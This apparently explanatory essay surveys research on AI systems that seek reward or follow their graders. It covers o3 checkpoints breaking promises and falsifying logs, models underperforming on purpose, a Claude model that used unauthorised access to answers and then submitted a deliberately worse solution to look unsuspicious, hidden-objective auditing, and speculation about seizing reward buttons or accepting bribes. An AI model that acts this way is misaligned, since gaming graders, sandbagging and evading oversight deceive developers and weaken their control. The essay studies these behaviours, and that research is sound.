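Training can also reinforce one goal over another because the system happened to try it first. Geodesic illustrates this with simulations in which two strategies earn the same reward and start out equally common. If training followed the exact average update, neither would pull ahead. But real training uses a limited number of attempts at each step. The strategy that turns up more often in the first few successes gets more reinforcement, which makes it turn up even more often.

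Suppose each of the two successful strategies appears in 5% of attempts and the other 90% fail. A batch of eight attempts then has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. In 82% of the batches with a success, only one of the two strategies appears, so only that one is reinforced. With 64 attempts per batch, only one strategy appears in 7% of the batches with a success. In the simulations, larger batches and smaller updates also made the outcome depend less on luck. Some starting mixes that should have led to honest work led to a hack instead when early attempts happened to include it.

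Geodesic applies the same mathematics to a system's motives, since two motives that produce the same behaviour in training earn the same reward. Suppose a model acts on an aligned motive in 6% of attempts and a misaligned one in 4%. Both always succeed in training, and the other 90% of attempts always fail. Under the exact average update, by the time 99% of attempts succeed, the aligned motive accounts for about 91.5% of all attempts and the misaligned one for about 7.5%. If the starting shares are swapped, the final shares are swapped too. The reward rises along the same curve in both cases, so developers who watch only the reward can't tell which motive is becoming dominant. They would find out only in a new situation where the two motives led to different behaviour.

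The starting shares come from earlier training, so Geodesic wants developers to study a model's motives before reinforcement learning begins. The effect depends on how the toy model represents strategies, and Geodesic says its simulations don't prove that language models behave this way.

Barzdukas and colleagues used language models to show how such a difference can outlast further training. They taught a model to respond as one of several characters, each of which answered questions from some years and not from others. Rewarding correct answers to questions marked 2025 improved the model on those questions, but it still did badly on questions marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 questions then improved its answers to those but not to the 2027 questions. As with Alice and Bob, the researchers had put the characters into the model themselves.

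An early lead matters less when strategies differ in how well they work. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers used different mixes of two kinds of problem to train models that already knew more than one way of reasoning. In mixes of 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy, and the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of problems that suited it. Forward-style reasoning became more common in the uneven mixes because the models had learned to match the method to the problem, not because an early lead had grown. So if reward-seeking works better on some tasks than on others, training may teach a model to use it on those tasks without making it the model's general goal.

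### What both sides accept

Part of this dispute is about words. "The agent" can mean either the learning algorithm or the trained policy, so Ngo suggests stating separately what each one optimises. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on systems that acquire their own goals in training, questions whether Turner's view is new. He says one can call reward an objective and still accept that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing what the model already computes, and that it doesn't encode the model's own goal.

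Both sides therefore accept that reward shapes a system's goals without specifying them. They disagree about how much developers can predict from the reward alone. Ngo works on the assumption that rewarding bad behaviour tends to produce bad motives. For example, agents rewarded for lying will tend to become less honest. Turner agrees about obvious cases like this, but says he has relatively little idea how to change a reward function so that the agent develops better goals.

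## Experiments on whether language models follow their graders

Researchers have begun to measure how often real training runs produce a system that follows its grader, because they can't settle this with arguments about selection and reinforcement. Measuring it is difficult mainly because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that serves its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

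The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where that goal conflicts with the intended one, such as levels with the cheese in another part of the maze. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts its grader will score well on the new cases too, so training won't penalise its reward-seeking.

Experimenters could instead tell the model in its prompt that the grader and the user want different things, and see which one it obeys. But capable models may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. Another called the grader's stated preference a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership. Both would have passed as models that don't care about graders. These transcripts show that models can game such a test, but not how often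 they do, because the researchers picked them by hand.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers generate thousands of documents that treat a false claim as common knowledge, then train the model to predict the text, as in pretraining. The model learns the claim as background knowledge instead of reading it in a prompt, where it might seem suspicious. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had used such documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then acted in line with those preferences.

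The false claims concerned three choices of programming style that have no right answer: whether to build a list in one line, with a comprehension, or item by item in a loop; whether to put text in single or double quotation marks; and whether a program should catch its errors and carry on or stop as soon as something goes wrong.

Giving a model a single false belief about what its grader prefers isn't enough to show whether the model follows its grader. In early experiments, models that the team had trained to serve a known party changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to serve OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began to write comprehensions. In the same way, a model that serves users might adopt the grader's favourite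 style because it assumes that users like it too.

The final method prevents this by giving the grader and the users opposite preferences. The researchers train one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The documents describe only what each party wants, because a copy that read about AI models obeying the grader might simply imitate them.

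For a feature f, such as comprehensions, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

Some invented figures show how it works.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them | Comprehensions when users want them | Grader gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the grader | 95% | 5% | +90 points |
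| Follows users | 5% | 95% | −90 points |
| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A model influenced equally by the grader and the users would also have a gap of 0, so the gap measures the grader's influence only relative to one other party. Besides users, the team compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law, which they expected to have the least influence on a model writing code.

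An effect can look small in percentage points when a model already uses one style nearly all the time, so the researchers usually report the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 97% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 75%.

### The o3 checkpoints

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement.

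The researchers tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Some were ordinary programming exercises, but ten put the model in a compromising position. In one, it had to write a function to file an airline's safety report, and every sensor reading was over the legal limit. In another, it learned that a script it could edit was about to shut down the machine it was working on. The researchers chose these scenarios because they expected ambiguity to make models think more about what a grader wants. In this part of the study, they looked only at the style of the code, not at whether the model lied or sabotaged anything.

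The average gap in the grader's favour across the 14 evaluations grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader opposed. The researchers estimated the probability of a real increase at 1.000, to three decimal places, in all three comparisons. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and EU law. This suggests that the model wasn't just becoming more deferential to everyone it read about.

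The trend was uneven. On short Python problems, the gap almost certainly grew against all three parties. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that it had grown against users was only 0.17. Across the ten compromising scenarios, the probability that the gap had grown was above 0.95 in 20 of the 30 comparisons.

Later checkpoints might have followed the grader more just because they remembered the documents better. Among the answers with the longest reasoning in the ten compromising scenarios, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest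 checkpoint's answers in any of those ten scenarios, so the check depends on very few answers from that checkpoint.

The researchers also found that longer reasoning didn't explain the trend. They have not yet ruled out that a grader is simply a more natural thing to think about while programming than a user or a company's leadership. They suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to programming.

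### A promise to the supervisor

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so the team also applied the method to honesty. The new documents described tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewarded secretly breaking the rule to finish the task, while OpenAI's leadership demanded an honest admission of failure. In the other version, the grader rewarded the honest admission and the leadership demanded the secret rule-breaking.

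The researchers then gave the model a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
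| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high for the early checkpoint and about 68 times as high for the late checkpoint.

Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table. It broke its promise less often only after reading the version in which the grader rewarded honesty. In that version, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so the model was going against its developers' supposed wishes when it kept its word. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either version. The researchers suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more prominent in general.

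In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It considered reporting that it could not do the task, but its reasoning concluded that the tests would fail and the grader would not pass that answer, so it made the promise and broke it.

Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about the grader made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

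These results make a good score on a safety test harder to interpret, because a model may be honest only when a grader appears to be checking for honesty. This behaviour could also limit what safety training achieves. If developers reward such a model for keeping promises, it might learn only that this kind of grader rewards kept promises. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from an earlier study, in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

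### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows o3's actual aims, so the researchers also tested their method on models whose aims they knew. They made three such models, called model organisms, from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released for anyone to modify. One served the grader, one served users and one served OpenAI's leadership. For each one, the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to act for one party in a workspace full of conflicting requests, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing this party looked like the model's own aim, and trained the model on the result.

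On the short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each of the three models served. For example, the model that served the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. On the other three evaluations, the method still identified the right party for the models that served the grader and the leadership, but the model that served users leaned slightly towards the grader.

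The researchers attribute this result to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training a preference for users had worked least well. This is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users. But someone with only these three sets of results would have misjudged what the researchers had trained the model to do. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is therefore more reliable evidence than the size of the gap in any one model.

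Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both had learned to do so. As a more independent check, Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the original models on the short Python problems. They averaged the grader gap for comprehensions across the three opposing parties.

| Model | Original | After learning to edit tests |
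| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents did not mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why a model began to write in whatever style the grader supposedly preferred. This change in style is the study's best evidence that reward hacking and a general responsiveness to graders can develop together.

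It is less clear that the hacking caused the change, because the comparison is with the original models, not with models that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on tests they couldn't edit. The change for Kimi K2.5 is also small. Its gap over users rose only from 0 to 7 points, and when the team finetuned a smaller model five times on overlapping samples of documents, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points by chance alone.

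### What follows from following a grader

None of the models in these experiments saw a score. They acted on a belief about what a grader rewards, which is one way a signal maximiser could pursue a number it never sees. But a model could also act on such a belief without having a high score as its final goal, for example if it had a habit of recalling what earns marks on a given kind of task and then doing it.

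The results also don't distinguish signal maximisers, which please the grader as an end in itself, from schemers, which do so to protect some other aim. A variant of the experiment might distinguish them by teaching one copy of a model that its grader decides what happens to it later, and another copy that the grader has no power over its future. A signal maximiser should pursue a high score in both cases, but a schemer should do so only when the grader can affect its future.

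Some of the models may even have been trying to serve OpenAI. A company's grader shows what the company rewards, so a model might take it as better evidence of the company's wishes than a memo from its leadership. Documents that directly state the leadership's wishes make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that something they did not test, such as OpenAI's written specification for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

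The model also couldn't alter the grader. It could only write one style of code or another, or keep or break a promise, so the study doesn't show whether the late checkpoint would treat its grader as something it could change, as the agent in Cohen's argument does. Most of the tasks were short, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would give up reward now for more reward later.

The researchers draw conclusions about the original model from the behaviour of finetuned copies, but finetuning might change more than the intended belief, and they did not broadly compare the copies with the original on unrelated tasks. In a separate trial, Apollo's researchers used synthetic documents to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too well, to test whether it would underperform on purpose. It sometimes underperformed, but because it believed that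 developers had already erased the abilities it needed to do well.

The rise in the grader gap also comes from a single run of one model family, and other training runs might not produce it.

### Hacking and broader misbehaviour

Two earlier experiments by Anthropic looked at what models do when training rewards cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite them as a warning that reward-seeking could, in the extreme case, lead a model to try to seize control of the reward process. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues, investigated reward tampering in language models. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training.

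Højmark and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to treat the grader's approval and the real task as separate targets. If so, developers might limit the damage by telling the model during training that the hack is allowed. This method, called inoculation prompting, helps only partly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

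The o3 run looks different. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) ran some of the tests from the 2025 Anthropic paper on checkpoints from the same part of o3's training and found no misaligned behaviour. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare throughout. In other tests the checkpoints did falsify logs and break rules, but they never acted like a villain who enjoys doing harm.

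So the grader gap grew in a run where training rarely rewarded hacks that the researchers could detect. This counts against the idea that a model becomes a reward-seeker only if it is often rewarded for cheating. Thinking about the grader may also help a model with honest work, for example by helping it guess which requirements a hidden test checks.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Schoen and Nitishinskaya read what models wrote before acting to study what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it has been given. Such reasoning became more common during o3's training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In one test it increased steadily while the total length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the model wasn't just writing more about everything.

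Some of this text reads like the thoughts of an episodic signal maximiser. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted in private. While it considered how to "maximize final reward", it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

But the model's reasoning is often hard to interpret. During training, it increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this. It also used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" almost interchangeably. A forum post, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, describes nested speculation about what "they" want the model to think, which "permits nearly any interpretation".

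A model may also stop writing such thoughts down but keep acting on them. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming: late checkpoint | Metagaming: released model | Misaligned actions: late checkpoint | Misaligned actions: released model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
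| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't tell whether the model behind the apparent success in the first row came to report the logs honestly for good reasons or still thought about its grader without saying so. Further training did not remove metagaming everywhere. In a test with an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal activity instead. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that the internal activity of its model Claude Fable 5 differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit. This difference grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is better evidence than a written remark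 because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour. It still doesn't show that the model wanted the reward, since knowing what the grader checks is useful for many purposes.

A model that reasons about its grader may also aim for less than the highest score. In another case that Højmark and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It wrote that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An episodic signal maximiser might do this if it expected someone to catch the cheating and lower its score, while a schemer might do it to avoid retraining.

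### Models that think about their own training

The second row of the table fits poorly with the view that o3 simply wants a high score. In this test, the model learns that if it does well on a set of questions, its developers will erase some of its abilities and not deploy it. The released model deliberately did badly in about a tenth of attempts, whereas a system that cared only about its score on the questions would answer as many correctly as it could. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model did badly at least partly because of the consequences for deployment. They also tested checkpoints from across the training run with the rule reversed, so that a low score would block deployment. Talk of being evaluated increased significantly from earlier to later checkpoints under the original rule, but not under the reversed one.

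This behaviour could still be reward-seeking if the model guessed that some hidden grader would reward it for protecting its deployment, and pursued that reward instead of the score on the questions. But if any behaviour can count as an attempt to please some imagined grader, the reward-seeking hypothesis predicts very little.

Later in 2026, Højmark and Newman noticed in transcripts from routine tests that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). Sometimes it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future, and took this into account when choosing what to do. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

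An episodic signal maximiser has no reason to have such thoughts. Suppose a dishonest report would score 1 and an honest one 0.8. A model that wants only the reward in this episode writes the dishonest report, whatever training then reinforces, while a model that wants later versions of itself to be honest may accept the lower score. The published description doesn't say whether GLM-5.3 ever gave up reward in this way. Where honesty also scored best, a signal maximiser would have acted as GLM-5.3 did.

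In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* (2026), OpenAI describes similar reasoning by one of its models during training. Sometimes the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked its trainers to exclude an output from training or to give an attempt a negative reward.

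A model's request for a negative reward is hard to reconcile with wanting a high reward in the current episode. But the model might still be seeking a higher score if it expected its grader to reward candour and ignore the request. Experimenters could test this by always giving a negative reward when the model asks for one. A signal maximiser that understood this rule would stop asking, unless it also wanted reward in later episodes and expected the penalty to increase it.

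After reading many transcripts, Højmark and Newman guess that GLM-5.3's habit developed out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to reason about what its grader will reward is one step away from reasoning about how that reward will affect it. If they are right, training could first produce something like an episodic signal maximiser and later turn it into a system that has goals beyond the episode.

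They are concerned because a schemer would need the same skill. A model that behaves well in training to protect its goals has to predict which of its actions will change it. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting the goals its developers intended. In this way, it resembles the agent in the story Turner approved, which avoids tricking people so that training won't turn it into an agent that does. A model with worse goals could protect them by the same reasoning.

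## Whether the disposition can be trained on purpose and kept

The o3 checkpoints came to follow their grader during a training run aimed at capabilities. Developers might also try to train a signal maximiser on purpose, because experimenters need models with known goals to practise on and some researchers think a signal maximiser would be a safer fallback than a schemer. For example, one reader commenting on Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) suggests that training AIs to want reward within each episode might make them less likely to scheme for long-run goals, at least for an intermediate period.

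For either purpose the goal has to be robust, meaning that it holds in situations unlike those that produced it:

- **Unfamiliar graders.** A system that has learned to please one reward model should also pursue the score of a test suite it has never met.
- **Conflict.** It should choose the score when the score and the task come apart.
- **Growing capability.** It should still want the score once it has many more ways to get it.
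- **No grader.** It should act on the goal in some predictable way when nothing is scoring it.
- **Reflection.** It should keep the goal after thinking about whether to keep it.

A system could pass all five tests and still be dangerous. For example, the agent in Cohen's argument keeps its goal while it builds defences around the camera.

### A button on the wall

Byrnes describes the most direct way to make one of his continually learning agents want something very close to its reward. He calls the plan "terrible", but expects people to be tempted by it. It has five steps:

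1. Let the agent learn how the world works, for instance from videos, in a closed training environment.
2. Turn off its other sources of reward, such as curiosity, and reset its learned value function to zero, so that no earlier desires compete.
3. Wire the reward function to a physical button, and give the agent a video feed of people pressing it.
4. Press the button a few times. Telling the agent about the button isn't enough, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them and not by hearing about them.
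5. Offer to press the button in return for work, and always keep the promise.

Byrnes expects the agent to want the button press because it is easy to notice and comes just before every reward. A wish to be helpful is much more abstract and would be harder to instil. He doesn't think the agent would need millions of presses, just as a person who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can book another table and work out which bus to take.

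The work could be ambitious. In one of his examples, the developer gives the agent $100,000 and promises to press the button if it makes $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the developer waits a year before pressing, so that lawyers, accountants and the police have time to uncover any wrongdoing. This motivates only an agent that looks far ahead. For an agent that discounted reward by 1% a day, a press a year away would be worth less than 3% of an immediate one. But an agent patient enough to wait a year would also be able to spend months on a plan to seize the button.

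One commenter doubted that the desire would last, because people addicted to drugs often wish they didn't want the drug, or look for a better one. A clever agent might likewise treat its craving for the button as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it, or come to want the mental state that a press produces. Byrnes replied that addicts want to quit because the drug competes with other things they care about, whereas this agent would have no other drives left. He also said that other red buttons would soon lose their appeal, as he had said of the video of a press.

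His reply deals better with old desires than with new ones. Another commenter asked whether the agent, in learning to judge its plans, would come to value signs that a press was likely, such as a person walking towards the button, or things that usually help it get presses, such as relevant knowledge. When it later reflected on its goals, it might decide to keep valuing some of these for their own sake. Continued learning may not correct this, because knowledge does help the agent get presses.

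Even if the plan works, the agent isn't quite a signal maximiser, because it wants a person to press the button, which is a goal about the world. That goal is still very convenient for whoever controls the agent's reward. Byrnes compares the desire to wanting to eat when hungry. He thinks the agent probably wouldn't also want reward itself, but he can't rule it out. He sees no conflict with Turner's view, because he claims only that developers could produce the desire for the button press if they tried.

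He expects it to fail as a safety plan once the agent can seize the button or manipulate the person who presses it. The agent would then probably want to get rid of most or all humans, since they might interfere. Before that point, developers could try rewarding it with a button press for a plan to align its successors, but it would get the press for convincing them, whether or not the plan was sound. They could have two copies debate and reward the more persuasive one, but both copies would gain by cooperating to get control of the buttons.

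Byrnes quotes an older scheme from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the reward is a series of secret numbers that the AI cannot forge. Each number provides 99% of the utility the AI could still gain, so the next one is worth 0.99 out of a possible 1 and all the later ones together are worth 0.01. Suppose rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing everything, while cooperating carries a 1% risk of losing the next number. Rebelling is then worth at most 0.98 and cooperating at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the AI cooperates, but the margin is small. If the AI thought there was a 3% chance that its operators would not give it the number, cooperating would be worth only about 0.97. Bostrom raised this problem of trust himself, and Byrnes considers the scheme only marginally better than a button on a wall.

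Developers could instead hide the button. They would pause the agent after it sent an email, score the email, and deliver the reward as the agent resumed, so that sending a good email felt satisfying in itself. Byrnes doesn't think this is safe either, because he expects such an agent to learn to value seeming to do the task and not getting caught.

### A model that does what it thinks reward models like

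Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer to a signal maximiser, using a real language model. They wanted to give a model a known but hidden goal so that other researchers could practise finding it. They first invented 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that tell users to see a doctor.

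The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented all 52 biases as real. They then trained it on sample answers that exploited 47 of them, and after that used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the same 47 biases. The other five biases appeared in the documents, but no later training rewarded Haiku for exploiting them.

The model began to exploit those five too, for example by ending poems with verses about the poem itself. The researchers then put several news articles in the prompt, one of them about a newly discovered bias, and asked a question about a different article. After reading that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of code, the model put a pointless code block into an answer about solar panels. Articles about the biases of other parties, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, had less effect. This difference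 was close to zero before the training on sample answers and grew as training went on.

The model did much less of this when the team skipped the synthetic documents, so it seems to have acted on beliefs about reward models and not just memorised 47 tricks. It would pass the test of unfamiliar graders, at least for small changes in what a grader rewards. In ordinary conversations, it chose the grader's supposed preferences over the user's.

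It is less clear whether the model is a signal maximiser. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including some outside training, and that it may have other objectives, even conflicting ones. Their tests involved additions to an answer that took little effort, so they don't show what the model would give up for a high score, or whether it would alter a reward model if it could. As with the grader gap in o3, the model might pursue approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

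Another possible explanation is that the model learned to imitate the AI systems described in its training documents. One of the sample documents describes AI coding tools that name variables in the style that reward models supposedly score highly. The test with news articles is some evidence against this explanation, because the published example describes what reward models score highly and not how AI assistants respond.

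The team also trained the model to hide its goal. One of the 47 biases was that reward models give very low scores to any admission that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model.

| Team | What it could use | Researcher-hours | Found the goal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
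| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but without tools for reading internal features | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Over 70 | No |

All three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they received. If a model's beliefs about graders had come from many scattered sources, investigators would have no such documents to find.

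Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the higher-scoring one. The goal again carried over to five held-out biases, but it carried over less well when the researchers only trained the model to copy high-scoring answers. After further training to conceal the goal, the model almost never confessed it, even to questioners who already knew about it.

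In the replication, one internal feature was active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the synthetic documents. This suggests that the separate behaviours share a mechanism. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, such as chemistry, so it is unclear what the feature represents.

### When nothing is scoring the system

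Developers usually stop training a model before they deploy it, so a deployed signal maximiser may have no reward to pursue. Redwood Research's work on fitness-seekers distinguishes two ways such a model might respond. It might act as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, or it might weight its desire for reward by the probability that it is in training, so that its other motives have more influence when training seems unlikely.

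Suppose a coding agent mainly wants a high score but also cares a little about helping its user. Hiding a flaw in its work will raise its score by 0.2 if someone is grading it. Being honest is worth 0.05 to it on the same scale. An agent that always assumes it is in training compares 0.2 with 0.05 and hides the flaw. An agent that thinks there is a 1% chance it is in training, and multiplies the 0.2 by that chance, compares 0.002 with 0.05 and reports the flaw. It would hide the flaw only if it thought the chance was above 25%.

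Training gives some reason to expect the first kind of agent, because a model that puts in less effort whenever it wrongly thinks it is deployed will get less reward. But this pressure may be weak. If a model is never more than 50% sure during training that it is deployed, training hasn't tested what it does when it is 99% sure. The model that Marks and colleagues trained went on exploiting biases in ordinary chats that didn't mention a grader, but nobody gave it convincing evidence that no reward model would score its answers.

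A model that weighs the probability is safer only if its other motives are good. If the small motive in the example were a wish for power, strong evidence of deployment would make the agent more dangerous.

Developers could avoid the problem by continuing to train the model on its real work, so that a reward always exists. Redwood Research points out that this creates other problems. Training against every fault that developers notice may teach a model to hide its faults. Rewarding the model for the success of the whole deployment could make an episode last months. A model that maintains the company's software may also be maintaining the code that trains it.

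### Offers from other parties

A system that anyone can easily satisfy is open to bribery. A rival company could promise it a high score in return for help against its developers, much as Cohen's agent might promise maximal reward to its guards. If honest work would earn 0.8, and the system expects 1 if the rival wins and keeps its promise and 0 otherwise, it should accept once it thinks the chance of that is above 80%. The promise would be fairly credible, since someone who already controls the computers can raise a score with almost no effort.

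Mallen thinks such offers might influence a system even if nobody makes them. Whoever holds power in future could reward the AI systems that had helped them. They could also run simulations of past situations and reward the simulated systems for helping, so a system that suspects it is in a simulation might help in order to get the reward. Even an episodic signal maximiser might respond, because someone could later change its stored score, as in the sealed-room design. Mallen calls this possibility quite uncertain, and it requires a system that takes very speculative reasoning seriously.

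Developers would therefore want to train a model to seek a high score from them specifically. Mallen suggests training several copies of a model in situations that look identical, with each copy rewarded according to a different person's scoring rule. The developers would deploy only the copy that they had rewarded. He also considers raising a model's confidence that its developers will stay in control, but this could mean giving it false beliefs, which would probably make its strategic advice worse.

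### What survives reflection

Mallen doubts that a goal of immediate reward is stable. A system that pursues only a high score now has no reason to preserve that goal, but if it also has a weak long-term goal, it has a reason to protect that one and pass it on. If the system reflects on its goals, the long-term goal may override the goal of immediate reward, even though it started out weaker.

An ambitious goal might need to arise only once to spread. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent that share notes, and one copy picks up such a goal. If each copy with the goal has a 10% chance each day of converting another, their number will at first double about every week. Mallen suggests that the goal could start when an agent receives a task so large that it has to think about long-term influence, when it covers up a mistake and then has to hide the cover-up, or when it concludes that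 no reward exists and starts to ask what it wants instead. As a real example of a trait that spread, he cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X, though that trait had nothing to do with reward.

The concept of reward may also stop being useful as a system becomes more capable. A coding agent can use a score to choose which of two repairs to submit. It is less clear what wanting a high score would lead an agent to do if it had complete control over the scoring process, or had to choose how to use the resources of other stars.

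Byrnes expects nearly the opposite for the agents he has in mind. He thinks they will almost certainly understand how their values could change and will want to keep them. Both views could be right if the agents differ in how far ahead their goals extend. An agent that wants presses for years to come has a reason to preserve that goal, while an episodic signal maximiser has no comparable reason. If so, developers face a trade-off, because the agent with the longer horizon is more likely to keep its goal but also more likely to seize control of its signal.

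Keeping a system episodic may be difficult. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) points out that language models learn from text that usually refers to an AI as a single entity with one name. Developers also train models to have a consistent character. Early in reinforcement learning, a model may therefore treat "my reward" as including the reward of all its copies, and so value reward in other episodes too.

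These arguments about reflection are mostly speculation. Researchers could test them by taking a model like the one Marks and colleagues trained, letting it work for a long time while keeping notes for itself, and checking periodically whether it still followed newly announced biases.

### Honest tests

Developers who suspect that they have trained a signal maximiser can run an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the system full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. The system can then set its reward to the maximum, and an episodic signal maximiser should do so even if this stops the developers from deploying it.

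Suppose that ordinary work earns 0.8, and that accepting the offer earns 1 if it is genuine and 0 if it is a trick. An episodic signal maximiser should accept if it is more than 80% sure that the offer is genuine. A long-horizon signal maximiser also counts the reward it would lose later. If accepting meant losing the reward from 100 later episodes at 0.8 each, it would give up 80 to gain 0.2, so it would refuse. The test therefore detects only signal maximisers that have short horizons and trust their developers.

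Developers can earn that trust by being honest for a long time, or they can try to train a model to believe such offers. They can also gather other evidence, for example by keeping some high-quality checks out of training and seeing whether the model cheats on them. Cheating would show that something was wrong, but not that the model wanted reward for its own sake.

How developers use the result matters more than the test itself. Suppose that, of 100 candidate models, 10 have the intended goal, 80 are episodic signal maximisers and 10 have the goal of gaining influence in deployment. Suppose also that the test catches 90% of the signal maximisers and that all the others refuse the offer.

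| Kind of model | Before the test | After removing those that accept | Share of those left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended goal | 10 | 10 | 36% |
| Episodic signal maximiser | 80 | 8 | 29% |
| Wants influence in deployment | 10 | 10 | 36% |

A model that passes is now much more likely to have the intended goal, but it is also much more likely to seek influence, which further honest tests won't reveal. The eight remaining signal maximisers are the ones that did not treat the offer as genuine, so repeating the test may miss them again.

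Retraining a model that accepts the offer could be worse than discarding it, because the model might just learn that such offers are never genuine. Mallen adds that a model that had always pursued reward might turn the offer down anyway. Getting reward and surviving selection went together throughout training, so the model might regard an offer that separates them as a loophole to avoid.

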